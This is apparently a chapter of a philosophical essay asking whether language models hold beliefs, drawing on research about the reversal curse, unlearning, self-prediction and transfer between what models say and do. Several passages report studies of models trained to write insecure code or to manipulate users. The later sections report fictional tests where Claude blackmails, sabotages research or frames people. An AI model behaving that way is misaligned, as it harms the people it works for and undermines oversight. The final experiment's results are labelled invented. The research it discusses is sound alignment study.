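Rewording the training sentence doesn't help if the names stay in the same order, according to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), but adding a version with part or all of the sentence reversed can help. The likely explanation is that a network trained to predict the next word practises predicting Pfeiffer from Cruise when his name comes first, but gets no practice from those sentences at predicting Cruise from Pfeiffer. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words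 anywhere in a passage, show the reversal curse less. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for next-word models. If it works, the curse comes from how developers usually train these models and is avoidable.

A model that can name Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother but can't name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son may still have stored a proposition. Believing that she is his mother is nearly the same as believing that he is her son, so a model with this belief might be expected to answer both questions. But how a fact is indexed can limit how it is retrieved. A printed telephone directory lists complete facts about who has which number, yet it is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have, because its entries are ordered by name. People have similar trouble. Many can give the next line of a song at once but have to start from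 the beginning to find the line before.

A better test of whether the model has stored the whole fact would give both names and ask whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. A model that reliably answers yes, and answers no when the question names another actor's mother instead, has the information but can't retrieve it from her name alone. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. So the models could draw the inference, but they didn't retrieve the premise when asked about Pfeiffer.

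This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model contains a list of sentences it can consult for any purpose. It also doesn't meet Stich's standard for belief, since a belief should be able to combine with almost any other, and the model can use this information only when Cruise comes up. A dispositionalist could say that the model partly believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother. The practice-only view explains the reversal curse most simply, because someone who has practised a move in one direction often can't make it in the other. But it also has to explain why models can use facts across different wordings and languages.

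### Removing what the network has memorised

Merullo and colleagues tried to remove memorised text from a network without damaging its other abilities. Their method uses curvature, the quantity H in the influence formula. When many different inputs rely on the same direction of change in the weights, moving the weights that way raises the error on all of them, so the average curvature is high. A memorised passage may rely heavily on its own direction, but few other texts use it, so the average curvature there is low. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from ordinary text and removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model.

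Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4 per cent. It also lost most of a set of historical quotations, although nobody had told the method which texts to remove. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
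|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit affected rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy on questions about which company a chief executive runs, or who runs a company, fell 78 per cent from its original level, while accuracy on questions about a country's largest city hardly changed. Similarly, H.M. drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after his operation, presumably because he had walked through it thousands of times.

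The result for arithmetic is surprising, because Ruis and colleagues had found that their models did arithmetic by a general procedure. The two findings may concern different parts of the task, setting out the problem and calculating the answer. One question describes 20 sheep in Seattle, 80 in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse. The edited model set out the problem exactly as before, but added the numbers to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorised small sums, or that exact calculation may need components that few other tasks use.

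The figures for logic may slightly overstate how well the edited model reasons. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit seems to improve the model's reasoning about the expression "False or not True and False", which is false. The original model evaluates it as true, and the edited model evaluates it as false. But the edited model's working still wrongly treats "False or not True" as true. It gets the right answer only because it groups the terms wrongly, so that the final "and False" makes the whole expression false. A score based on final answers would count this as good reasoning.

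The edit produced a dissociation in only one direction, as we would expect from Bullinaria's networks. Facts have little in common with one another, and the rare ones were lost first, while rules that many inputs share survived. The method was also designed to keep whatever many inputs share, so it isn't surprising that general abilities survived. It is more informative that recalling a fact relies so much on components that other tasks rarely use. An edit that destroyed logical reasoning but left rare facts intact would be much better evidence that the two depend on different parts of the network.

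### Keeping facts outside the network

Developers can try to stop a network from memorising facts during training, rather than removing them afterwards. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, gave a model an external database during pretraining. Suppose the training text says that Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. The model learns to query the database for her date of birth, which is then inserted into the text. Training doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict "1815", so it does little to make the model memorise the date.

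Zhao and colleagues report that their models are competitive on standard tests with much larger ones that store more facts in their weights. People can also inspect and correct the database entry by entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026) develops the idea by moving the factual parts of sentences into an index with no fixed structure and training the model in when and how to consult it. KARLA is meant for people who already have a database and want a model to answer from it.

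Zhao and colleagues describe these models' knowledge as divided between the weights and the database. To query the database for Lovelace's date of birth, the network has to recognise that the name belongs to a person and that people have dates of birth, but it doesn't have to store the date itself.

Moving facts from a model's weights to a database doesn't obviously leave it with fewer beliefs, either. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it to find his way. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at the address in his notebook even before he looks it up. If they are right, moving a date from the weights to a database that the model always consults might only change where the belief is stored. A representationalist might even be more willing to attribute beliefs to the new system, because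 it contains a statement that anyone can read. But Otto wrote his entries because he thought they were true, whereas the model would use whatever the database contained.

### Whether the surviving skills need beliefs

A belief about who runs a company should explain how a model answers questions about that company, and the edit damaged those answers. The belief shouldn't be expected to explain how the model solves a logic puzzle. A defender of the practice-only view could argue that a model which loses many facts and still reasons well never needed beliefs to reason. That counts against an extreme belief view, on which every ability depends on particular stored facts, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

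The intellectualists' reply about H.M., that he needed fresh instructions each time, also applies to language models. Stanley and Krakauer support this reply in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) with an experiment by Roy and Park, who taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer say that the patients improved in "motor acuity", the smoothness and precision of a movement. In their view, a skill also includes knowing what to do, so a patient who needs the explanation again each day has not acquired the skill.

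H.M.'s learning remains hard to explain. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports evidence that unconscious adjustment of movements hinders people in mirror tasks, even after a few days of practice. The study also raises the question of how H.M. managed the task if he had only that kind of learning.

When the edited model answered questions with the source in the prompt, it was in a similar position to Roy and Park's patients. It did nearly as well as before because someone had supplied the facts. In the condolence example, the user also supplies facts, by telling the assistant that her father has died and pasting in the remark about the garden. The model's skill survives the loss of stored facts partly because the prompt provides new ones. A defender of the practice-only view can answer that a belief has to last, and that a model can use a sentence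 in a prompt without lastingly taking it to be true. That seems right about the sentence itself, but the model must also know what follows from it, and the prompt doesn't say that a dead man can't be thanked or that his daughter is likely to be grieving.

The experiments removed little general knowledge of this sort. Merullo and colleagues' edit left most common facts intact, and Zhao and colleagues' database supplied specific values, such as dates, in place of the model. The results do support a distinction between rare facts, which have to be learned one at a time and are easily lost, and abilities that many tasks share. This fits the mixed view fairly well, although a defender of the practice-only view can say that reciting facts and reasoning are two different practices, like swimming and chess. A stronger defense would need a model that had lost the common facts too and could still write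 the letter, but such a model would probably make basic errors, such as sometimes suggesting that the father be invited to the funeral.

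## Transfer between what a model says and what it does

Someone who learns that the last train leaves at 23:10 can both tell a friend and set off in time. She doesn't have to learn the two responses separately, because the same belief affects both. If language models store beliefs, training that changes what a model says about something should often change how it acts, and training on how it acts should change what it says.

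On the practice-only view, describing and doing are separate practices, and a model could master either one alone. Transfer is still possible on this view because human writing connects the two. In novels and memoirs, people who call themselves gamblers tend to gamble, so a network that predicts text well will learn to predict one from the other. The belief view also allows gaps between what a model says and what it does. A tone-deaf man may know that a minor third spans three semitones but be unable to sing one, and a smoker may believe that cigarettes will kill him but keep smoking. A gap is therefore evidence against belief mainly when the model had the skill to act on what it said and had no competing tendency to act differently.

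### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts and then use them. Twelve were literary terms such as "haiku" and "slant rhyme", nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time.

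Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. It had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example under constraints (such as a dialogue about friendship containing the word "gravity"), and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance of the concept.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
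|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

Random guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make a score of 1 equal chance. This makes classification look like the models' worst task, although they made more mistakes on the other two.

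The argument behind the test starts from how people misunderstand concepts. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition will reveal the mistake. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept label each relevant string as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human *f* that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding, named after villages said to be all façade, if it agrees with *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere. If models can have potemkin understanding, an exam that reliably tests whether people understand a concept may not do so for models.

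The weak point in Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it. Many English teachers could define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. In response to the worry that the tasks were too hard, the researchers give examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, rather than scores from people who took the same tests. Some of the answers were also matters of judgment, such as whether a Reddit post showed a given bias, which they decided by the majority view of three psychologists.

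They also consider the objection that one definition is too little evidence, since a teacher would want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula a few times. So they counted only concepts that a model had both defined and classified correctly several times, and then looked at its answers to ten further questions. Stricter requirements improved the results only modestly. But if passing meant getting all ten right, the test was hard, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would pass only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

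The paper's two checks of models against themselves are harder to interpret. In the first, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified its own work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in about 30% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini in fewer than 2%. In the second, a model wrote new questions on a concept, was told to answer them either correctly or with a slight error, and then graded the answers. GPT-4o and Claude were among the three most consistent models on this check, while o3-mini's grades did not match the intended correctness of its answers about a third of the time. If both checks measured how coherently a model grasps its concepts, they should not rank the models so differently.

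In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Someone who quickly writes a verse for a birthday card and reads it over could do the same, though Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers. GPT-4o's final answer suggests that it could apply the concept when judging a line but had trouble writing one that rhymed. Ryle's chess player, who recites every maxim but plays badly, has a similar problem, and he may well believe the maxims.

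The classification errors are harder to explain away like this, because deciding whether something is an instance of a concept requires little more than understanding the concept. They are evidence that these models can give a correct definition with a poor grasp of what it means.

### Correct reasoning and wrong choices

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes a gap between how a model answers an arithmetic question and how it explains the method. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and calculated the difference as 0.21. Yet when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it gave a correct explanation and applied the method to the same two numbers, this time giving 9.90 as larger. GPT-4o made the same mistake and justified it by citing software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

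Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and proposes that next-token training stores the description of a procedure and its execution as separate patterns, without making the description guide the execution. Zhang also argues that transformers can only approximate exact operations such as subtraction, and that larger models or better prompts won't remove the problem.

Claude's worked example counts partly against this diagnosis. The model got the comparison right once it had written out the method, so the description apparently guided the answer when it was in the text (as may happen when Claude adds two numbers digit by digit). Zhang regards written working as a workaround that doesn't fix the underlying problem, and limits the argument to models without tools or explicit reasoning steps, which excludes many current assistants. People also do long multiplication on paper, and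 we don't usually conclude from this that they don't understand multiplication.

A stronger case would be a model that writes down the right conclusion and then acts against it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found this in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model had fifty presses to earn as much as it could from a set of coloured buttons with unknown average rewards. A good player has to divide her presses between the best button so far and others that might be better. One standard method is to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often she has pressed it, and then press the button with the highest score. This leads her to try every button early on.

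The researchers told Gemma to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87 per cent of cases its calculation picked out the right button. Even then, it usually pressed something else. It pressed the right button 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for greedy choices, and it is unclear whether these are shares of all presses or only of those that followed correct reasoning.)

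Forgetting can't explain this, because the correct score was in the text the model had just written, and the model still didn't act on it. The practice-only view explains the result easily, since writing out an algorithm and playing a game are different activities, and a model may have learned them from different texts.

However, Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as the standard method when the setup made it try every button at the start. So it could act on information about the buttons, but it strongly tended to avoid untried ones. Schmied and colleagues also found that rewarding smaller Gemma models for the results of their own reasoning made them explore more, though still not enough.

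*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) measured a similar gap in two OpenAI models from 2025, using problems about competing cafés in a seaside town. In one problem, the model had to work out a rival's costs from its prices. A third model, GPT-5.2, judged separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle. Under ordinary prompts, the two tested models each gave 27 answers to three such problems. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 answers and applied it in none. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, identified it in 10 and applied it in 5.

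Singh then told the models to state their principles, make predictions from them and only then decide. GPT-5-mini now identified the principle in 7 answers and carried it out in 7, and Singh concludes that the gap had closed. But the paper's table still shows a gap of 14.8 per cent, or 4 answers. If the model identified the principle in those 4 answers but failed to carry it out, it did both in only 3 answers, and must have carried out the principle without identifying it in another 4. It would then have had some know-how that it didn't put into words. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but equal totals don't show that stating a principle led the model to act on it.

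### From conduct to self-description

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that what a model is trained to do can transfer to what it says. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to lotteries.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B on decisions such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, or how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer they graded matched the trained habit.

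Other habits transferred less well. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure in 82 to 85 per cent of answers. A larger Gemma model learned to steer people into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. It showed awareness of this aim in 56 to 72 per cent of answers, depending on the word and the training method.

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of these self-descriptions without retraining the network, by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Wang and colleagues had earlier taught a model to make risky choices through a steering vector alone, and the model also described itself as risk-seeking. One component caused both the choices and the description, which is the sort of evidence that Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires, and also what we would expect of a belief.

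But the component may be cruder than a belief. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is almost the same as a choice between lotteries, so a vector that pushes the model towards anything risky would produce the answer "risk" without any self-description. It wouldn't be a general tendency to confess to faults, though, because vectors trained on risky choices produced the right description of insecure code in only about a fifth of answers, and vectors trained on insecure code did even worse with risk.

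*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights. A model might learn, for example, to give a flat's price twice as much weight as its size. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. A push towards one word can't easily explain this result, because the models reported sets of numbers. The pretraining text couldn't have supplied those numbers either, because the weights were random.

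### Predicting ordinary conduct

Researchers had deliberately trained those habits into the models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could predict habits they already had. It covered nine models from six developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran the three largest both with and without written reasoning. The nine tests covered behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules.

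In one test, a user pushed back on a model's correct exam answers, and the researchers measured how often it abandoned them in each subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B answered "0%" for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation *r* between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that the predictions don't track behavior at all.

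| Basis for predicting a model's conduct | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI in general | 0.16 |
| Its own prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, about AI in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

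A model's account of itself thus predicted its behavior no better than its account of AI assistants in general. For behaviors where a high rate would be harmful, asking about "you" rather than about AI assistants in general also lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points. The larger models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than the smaller models', though the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at predicting the habits covered in training. But the training also changed those habits, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

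These results are consistent with the lottery experiments. A model trained to favour risk has one strong tendency that affects its answers to every question in the same way. To know whether it gives in more often on law than on chemistry, a model would need to compare many conversations, none of which it can remember. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a model may be able to report what it computes for a single prompt, but that a rate across many situations exists only in how the weights behave overall. A teacher would probably also do badly if asked to rank thirty topics by how often her pupils talk her out of the right answer.

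So the poor predictions are mainly evidence of poor self-knowledge, and a system can know little about itself while having many beliefs about other things. The predictions matter more for statements about what the speaker would do. When a person says "I would not lie to a customer", we normally take her to be expressing something that will also help stop her from lying. An assistant that produces the same sentence seems to be describing, in favourable terms, how AI assistants usually behave.

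### From description to conduct

Berglund and colleagues provided an early example of transfer in the other direction. In 2023 they trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, and found that a model could sometimes behave as described without having seen an example of the behavior.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a world of trading ships in which a dispatcher chooses a crew for each voyage. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both models then trained on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which the Charter and profit favoured the same crew. These examples taught the models the task but gave no evidence about which motive to act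 on.

Baines and colleagues then tested cases where the motives conflicted. With GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used, the version trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The documents must therefore have affected what the models did.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with decisions that put profit above the Charter, the rate at which the model followed the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. This happened even though the model had read 190 million tokens of documents about that world. The model also followed the Charter less often when doing so cost more. A similar change to the profit-seeking model's examples reduced its profitable choices from 92 to 46 per cent.

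The replacement hardly changed the Charter model's knowledge of the rules or how likely it was to state a preference for following them over making money. But one version acted on that stated preference nine times in ten, and the other about one time in eight.

A defender of the belief view can say that both versions kept their beliefs about what the Charter requires and that the 164 examples changed only the second version's goals, just as people can stop caring about a rule without forgetting it. This explains why the second version still knew the rules, but not why it falsely claimed to prefer them. In the lottery experiments, training on choices changed what models said about their preferences. It didn't here, perhaps because the documents had already given the model so much practice at praising the Charter. If so, the model's stated preference and its choice of crew had separate causes,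 as the practice-only view would predict.

Rules that the models had only read about also transferred poorly. In another version of the experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read the Charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations, because many of the documents described dispatchers applying the two rules to particular cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced those passages with general descriptions of the same length, both models improved less.

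The later training method also mattered. They took a Gemma 4 model that had read the Charter and trained it by reward instead of by example, again on cases where both motives led to the same answer. Without written reasoning, it followed the Charter only slightly more than a model that had never read it. With written reasoning, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway, much as Gemma 2 had worked out the right button and pressed another.

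Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use different methods, and that their own later training was deliberately brief. Their Charter was also invented, so the models had little else to connect it with.

### Good examples and stated reasons

Companies that train assistants can show a model examples of good conduct or give it documents that state and explain principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. When Anthropic published the constitution, it said that explaining the reasons behind its intentions made training more likely to produce good values.

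*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own experiments on this transfer. The main measure was how often a model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
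|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discussed ethics and values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such examples | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who faced dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on examples of the right action alone did surprisingly little, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped a great deal. The advice conversations are more relevant to transfer. In them, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only said what it thought the user should do, yet training on them changed what Claude did when it had an incentive to misbehave itself.

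The advice also generalised best on a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models.

A single set of values governing both advice and action would explain this well. But a defender of the practice-only view could reply that training may have taught Claude to write a thoughtful paragraph about ethics before acting, which makes blackmail an unlikely continuation. The reasons in these examples were part of the visible reply, since the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. The practice-only explanation would look right if the improvement vanished when the model had to act without explaining itself.

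The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of better responses. To get examples with reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, which may have improved the responses in other ways. The final rewrite of the advice made a very large difference, and it was meant to bring each response closer to the constitution, not just to add an explanation.

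After training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In the experiments with documents and stories, the improvement lasted through later training by reward. These results don't show whether documents work better or worse than examples, because the 65 per cent is for blackmail alone and the 22 per cent is an average over three scenarios. When Anthropic compared documents directly with conversations containing the same information, the documents were clearly better at teaching the model what the constitution says, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think that using principles and demonstrations together works best.

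Their results look more encouraging than those of Baines and colleagues, who found that a few contrary examples could undo the effect of what a model had read. This may be partly because Anthropic's later training generally supported the constitution, whereas the 164 shipping decisions contradicted the Charter. The Charter was also new to every model, but almost everything people have written about blackmail treats it as wrong, so documents condemning it could build on conduct and opinions that Claude had already learned from pretraining.

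## An experiment that would separate the answers

Experiments on transfer usually train a model on descriptions and test its behavior, or the other way round. Researchers could instead teach the same rule to two copies of a model, one through descriptions and the other through examples of behavior. They could then compare the copies directly and see what else each could do with the rule. The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

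Suppose a seller in a fictional town's market moves the scales to the left to signal that they will take no further offers. The buyer can then pay the asking price or leave, but shouldn't make another offer. This is a convention, since moving the scales to the right would have worked just as well. It can't be in any model's training data, because the researchers made it up.

### Three copies of one model

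The first copy trains on dialogues that follow the convention. In one, a buyer offers 8 for a bag of apricots priced at 10, the seller slides the scales to the left, and the buyer pays 10. Nobody explains the gesture. The second copy trains on documents that state the convention, such as guidebook pages and an article on local manners, but never describe a sale. The third copy gets no training on the market and serves as a control.

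Both sets of text need checking for leaks. A seller who says "the scales have moved, so stop asking" states the rule, and a letter about an aunt who put away her purse when the scales moved shows someone following it. The second leak could matter a lot, because Baines and colleagues' models followed undemonstrated rules less often when the documents gave only general descriptions.

To test conduct, the researchers write 400 new scenes in which the model plays a buyer. In one version of each scene the seller moves the scales to the left, and in the other he wipes them. The model passes if it stops making offers in the first version and keeps bargaining in the second. Without the second version, a model that had merely become reluctant to haggle would seem to have learned the rule.

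Next, the researchers ask each copy what it means when a seller moves the scales to the left. An experiment on recipes suggests that the form of the question can affect the result. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never mentioned the ban. After training, the model left out all five in about 90 per cent of dishes, up from 4 per cent. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

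The model had probably learned to suppress the words themselves, since it also became much less likely to mention the banned ingredients when listing what a professional chef would use. A model that avoids writing "garlic" can't easily say that it avoids garlic. (The market dialogues don't discourage any word the model would need to state the rule.) Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the ban, because its answers about what it would use predicted its recipes fairly well. However, the recipes in that comparison left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, so they can't have come from a model that had learned the ban. The models that Bozoukov and colleagues trained could often describe their habits correctly, so the recipe result may not be typical.

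The researchers should ask for the rule in several ways. *ICLWorld* (2026), a test of how well AI agents follow newly given rules, pairs every task with a multiple-choice question about the rule, to separate understanding the rule from carrying it out. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks a model to describe its coming response in words that, "if used as an instruction, would cause the behavior". The researchers could give such a description to the control and see whether it bargained correctly.

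The third test requires the model to combine the rule with a second fact. For example, the researchers tell the model that one seller's scales are bolted to the counter and ask what trouble he might have when bargaining. Someone who knows the rule can work out that the seller can't give the usual signal that he wants no more offers.

The second fact here is ordinary knowledge about bolts because, if the market experiment used two facts from separate training documents, a failure might only reflect how the model had learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact, but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps. They could combine two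 new facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and could often combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Researchers should also run the market experiment both with and without written reasoning.

The last test adds one sentence to the prompt: "Since the spring, sellers have moved their scales to the right where they used to move them to the left." This doesn't help the control, because the prompt doesn't include what either movement means. A copy that has the old rule can work out the new one. It should stop bargaining when the scales move to the right, state the new rule if asked, and identify that a wall to the right of the scales could cause a problem.

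### Working out transfer

Suppose the first two tests give these results:

| Measure | After dialogues | After documents | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conduct | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Correct statement of the rule | 14% | 95% | 5% |

If the control ignored the scales and stopped bargaining 28 per cent of the time whatever the seller did, it would still pass about 20 per cent of the scenes (0.28 × 0.72) by stopping in the first version and continuing in the second.

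Transfer compares the improvement from indirect training with the improvement from direct training. For conduct, it is

(55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 35 / 70 = 0.5.

Reading about the convention therefore improved conduct half as much as seeing people follow it. For stating the rule, transfer is

(14 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 9 / 90 = 0.1.

The dialogues thus did very little to help the model say what the gesture meant.

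Subtracting the control's score matters because a system can do well without learning the rule. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained small networks, which were not language models, on puzzles like Sudoku with a few extra rules. A network that received no information about the extra rules still solved 61 per cent of new puzzles of a familiar kind. Other networks received the rules as a symbolic description or as two solved examples. With new combinations of familiar rules, the description worked slightly better than the examples (99 per cent against 95). But when a rule combined elements that the networks had never seen together in training, those given the description did worse than those given no information, while examples still helped. Researchers should therefore report negative transfer when it occurs.

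With 400 scenes, the standard error of a score *p* is √(p(1 − p)/400). For a score of 55 per cent, this is about 2.5 percentage points, for a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 points. Transfer depends on three scores, and if their errors are independent, transfer to conduct is 0.5 ± 0.08 and transfer to statement is 0.1 ± 0.04.

Those margins account only for the choice of scenes. All 400 scenes concern the same convention, which might be unusually easy to learn from documents because pushing something aside resembles a refusal. If transfer varies between conventions with a standard deviation of 0.25, a result from one convention could easily differ from the average by that much, however many scenes the researchers wrote. With 25 conventions, the standard error of the average would be about 0.25/√25, or 0.05. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluations, cites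 work by Miller showing that standard errors can more than triple when researchers account for repeated sampling of the same items. The researchers should also repeat the training, because its results can vary. When Agarwal trained the recipe model by reward instead of by example, compliance had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across three runs.

### What each answer predicts

| Answer | Documents to conduct | Dialogues to statement | Inference | Revision |
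|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice-only view | Low, unless the model has practised turning descriptions into conduct | Low, unless it has practised describing conduct | Weak beyond familiar kinds of question | Conduct and statements change separately |
| Belief view | High | High | Good after either kind of training | Conduct, statements and inferences change together |
| Mixed view | Moderate or high | Low | Good after documents, weak after dialogues | Together after documents; little change after dialogues |
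| Deflationary view | Any result | Any result | Any result, but success makes "believes" a more useful word | The same |

The row for the mixed view is based on the assumption that a model acquires beliefs from statements and skills from examples. Someone who assumed a different division would make different predictions.

The invented results, 0.5 and 0.1, fit the mixed view best. But transfer alone isn't enough to choose between the views, because describing practices is itself a practice. People write guidebooks, etiquette manuals and stage directions, and other people write scenes that match them. A model trained on both could learn to turn a description into conduct the same way it learns to translate French into English.

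Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this ability in *Programming by Backprop*. They trained models on invented computer programs and tested whether the models could work out what a program would return without having its text in the prompt. Models trained only on the text of the tested programs had little or no success. But Qwen3-14B gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time after training first on 100 other programs with examples of their results, and then on the text of the tested ones. So the document-trained copy's 55 per cent in the market might depend largely on how often it had practised this sort of conversion.

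Low transfer is just as ambiguous. The dialogue-trained copy might have the rule but fail to retrieve it when asked for it directly, just as a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to say who her son is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from several earlier experiments that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Training on documents may also help in ways that the first test of conduct misses, such as by making later training on dialogues more effective. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tried something similar with fictional chatbots, one of which replied in words beginning with vowels. For GPT-4o mini, it found no significant difference between a copy trained on descriptions of the chatbots and one that wasn't.

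The inference and revision results can distinguish cases with the same transfer score. Suppose the dialogue-trained copy still states the rule only 14 per cent of the time and answers 15 per cent of the inference questions correctly, against 10 per cent for the control. Suppose also that, after the sentence about the spring, it still stops bargaining when the scales move to the left. It then seems to have a habit tied to one cue. But if it answers 65 per cent of the inference questions correctly and switches sides in 80 per cent of the scenes, it must have something more general, even though transfer to statement is still only 0.1.

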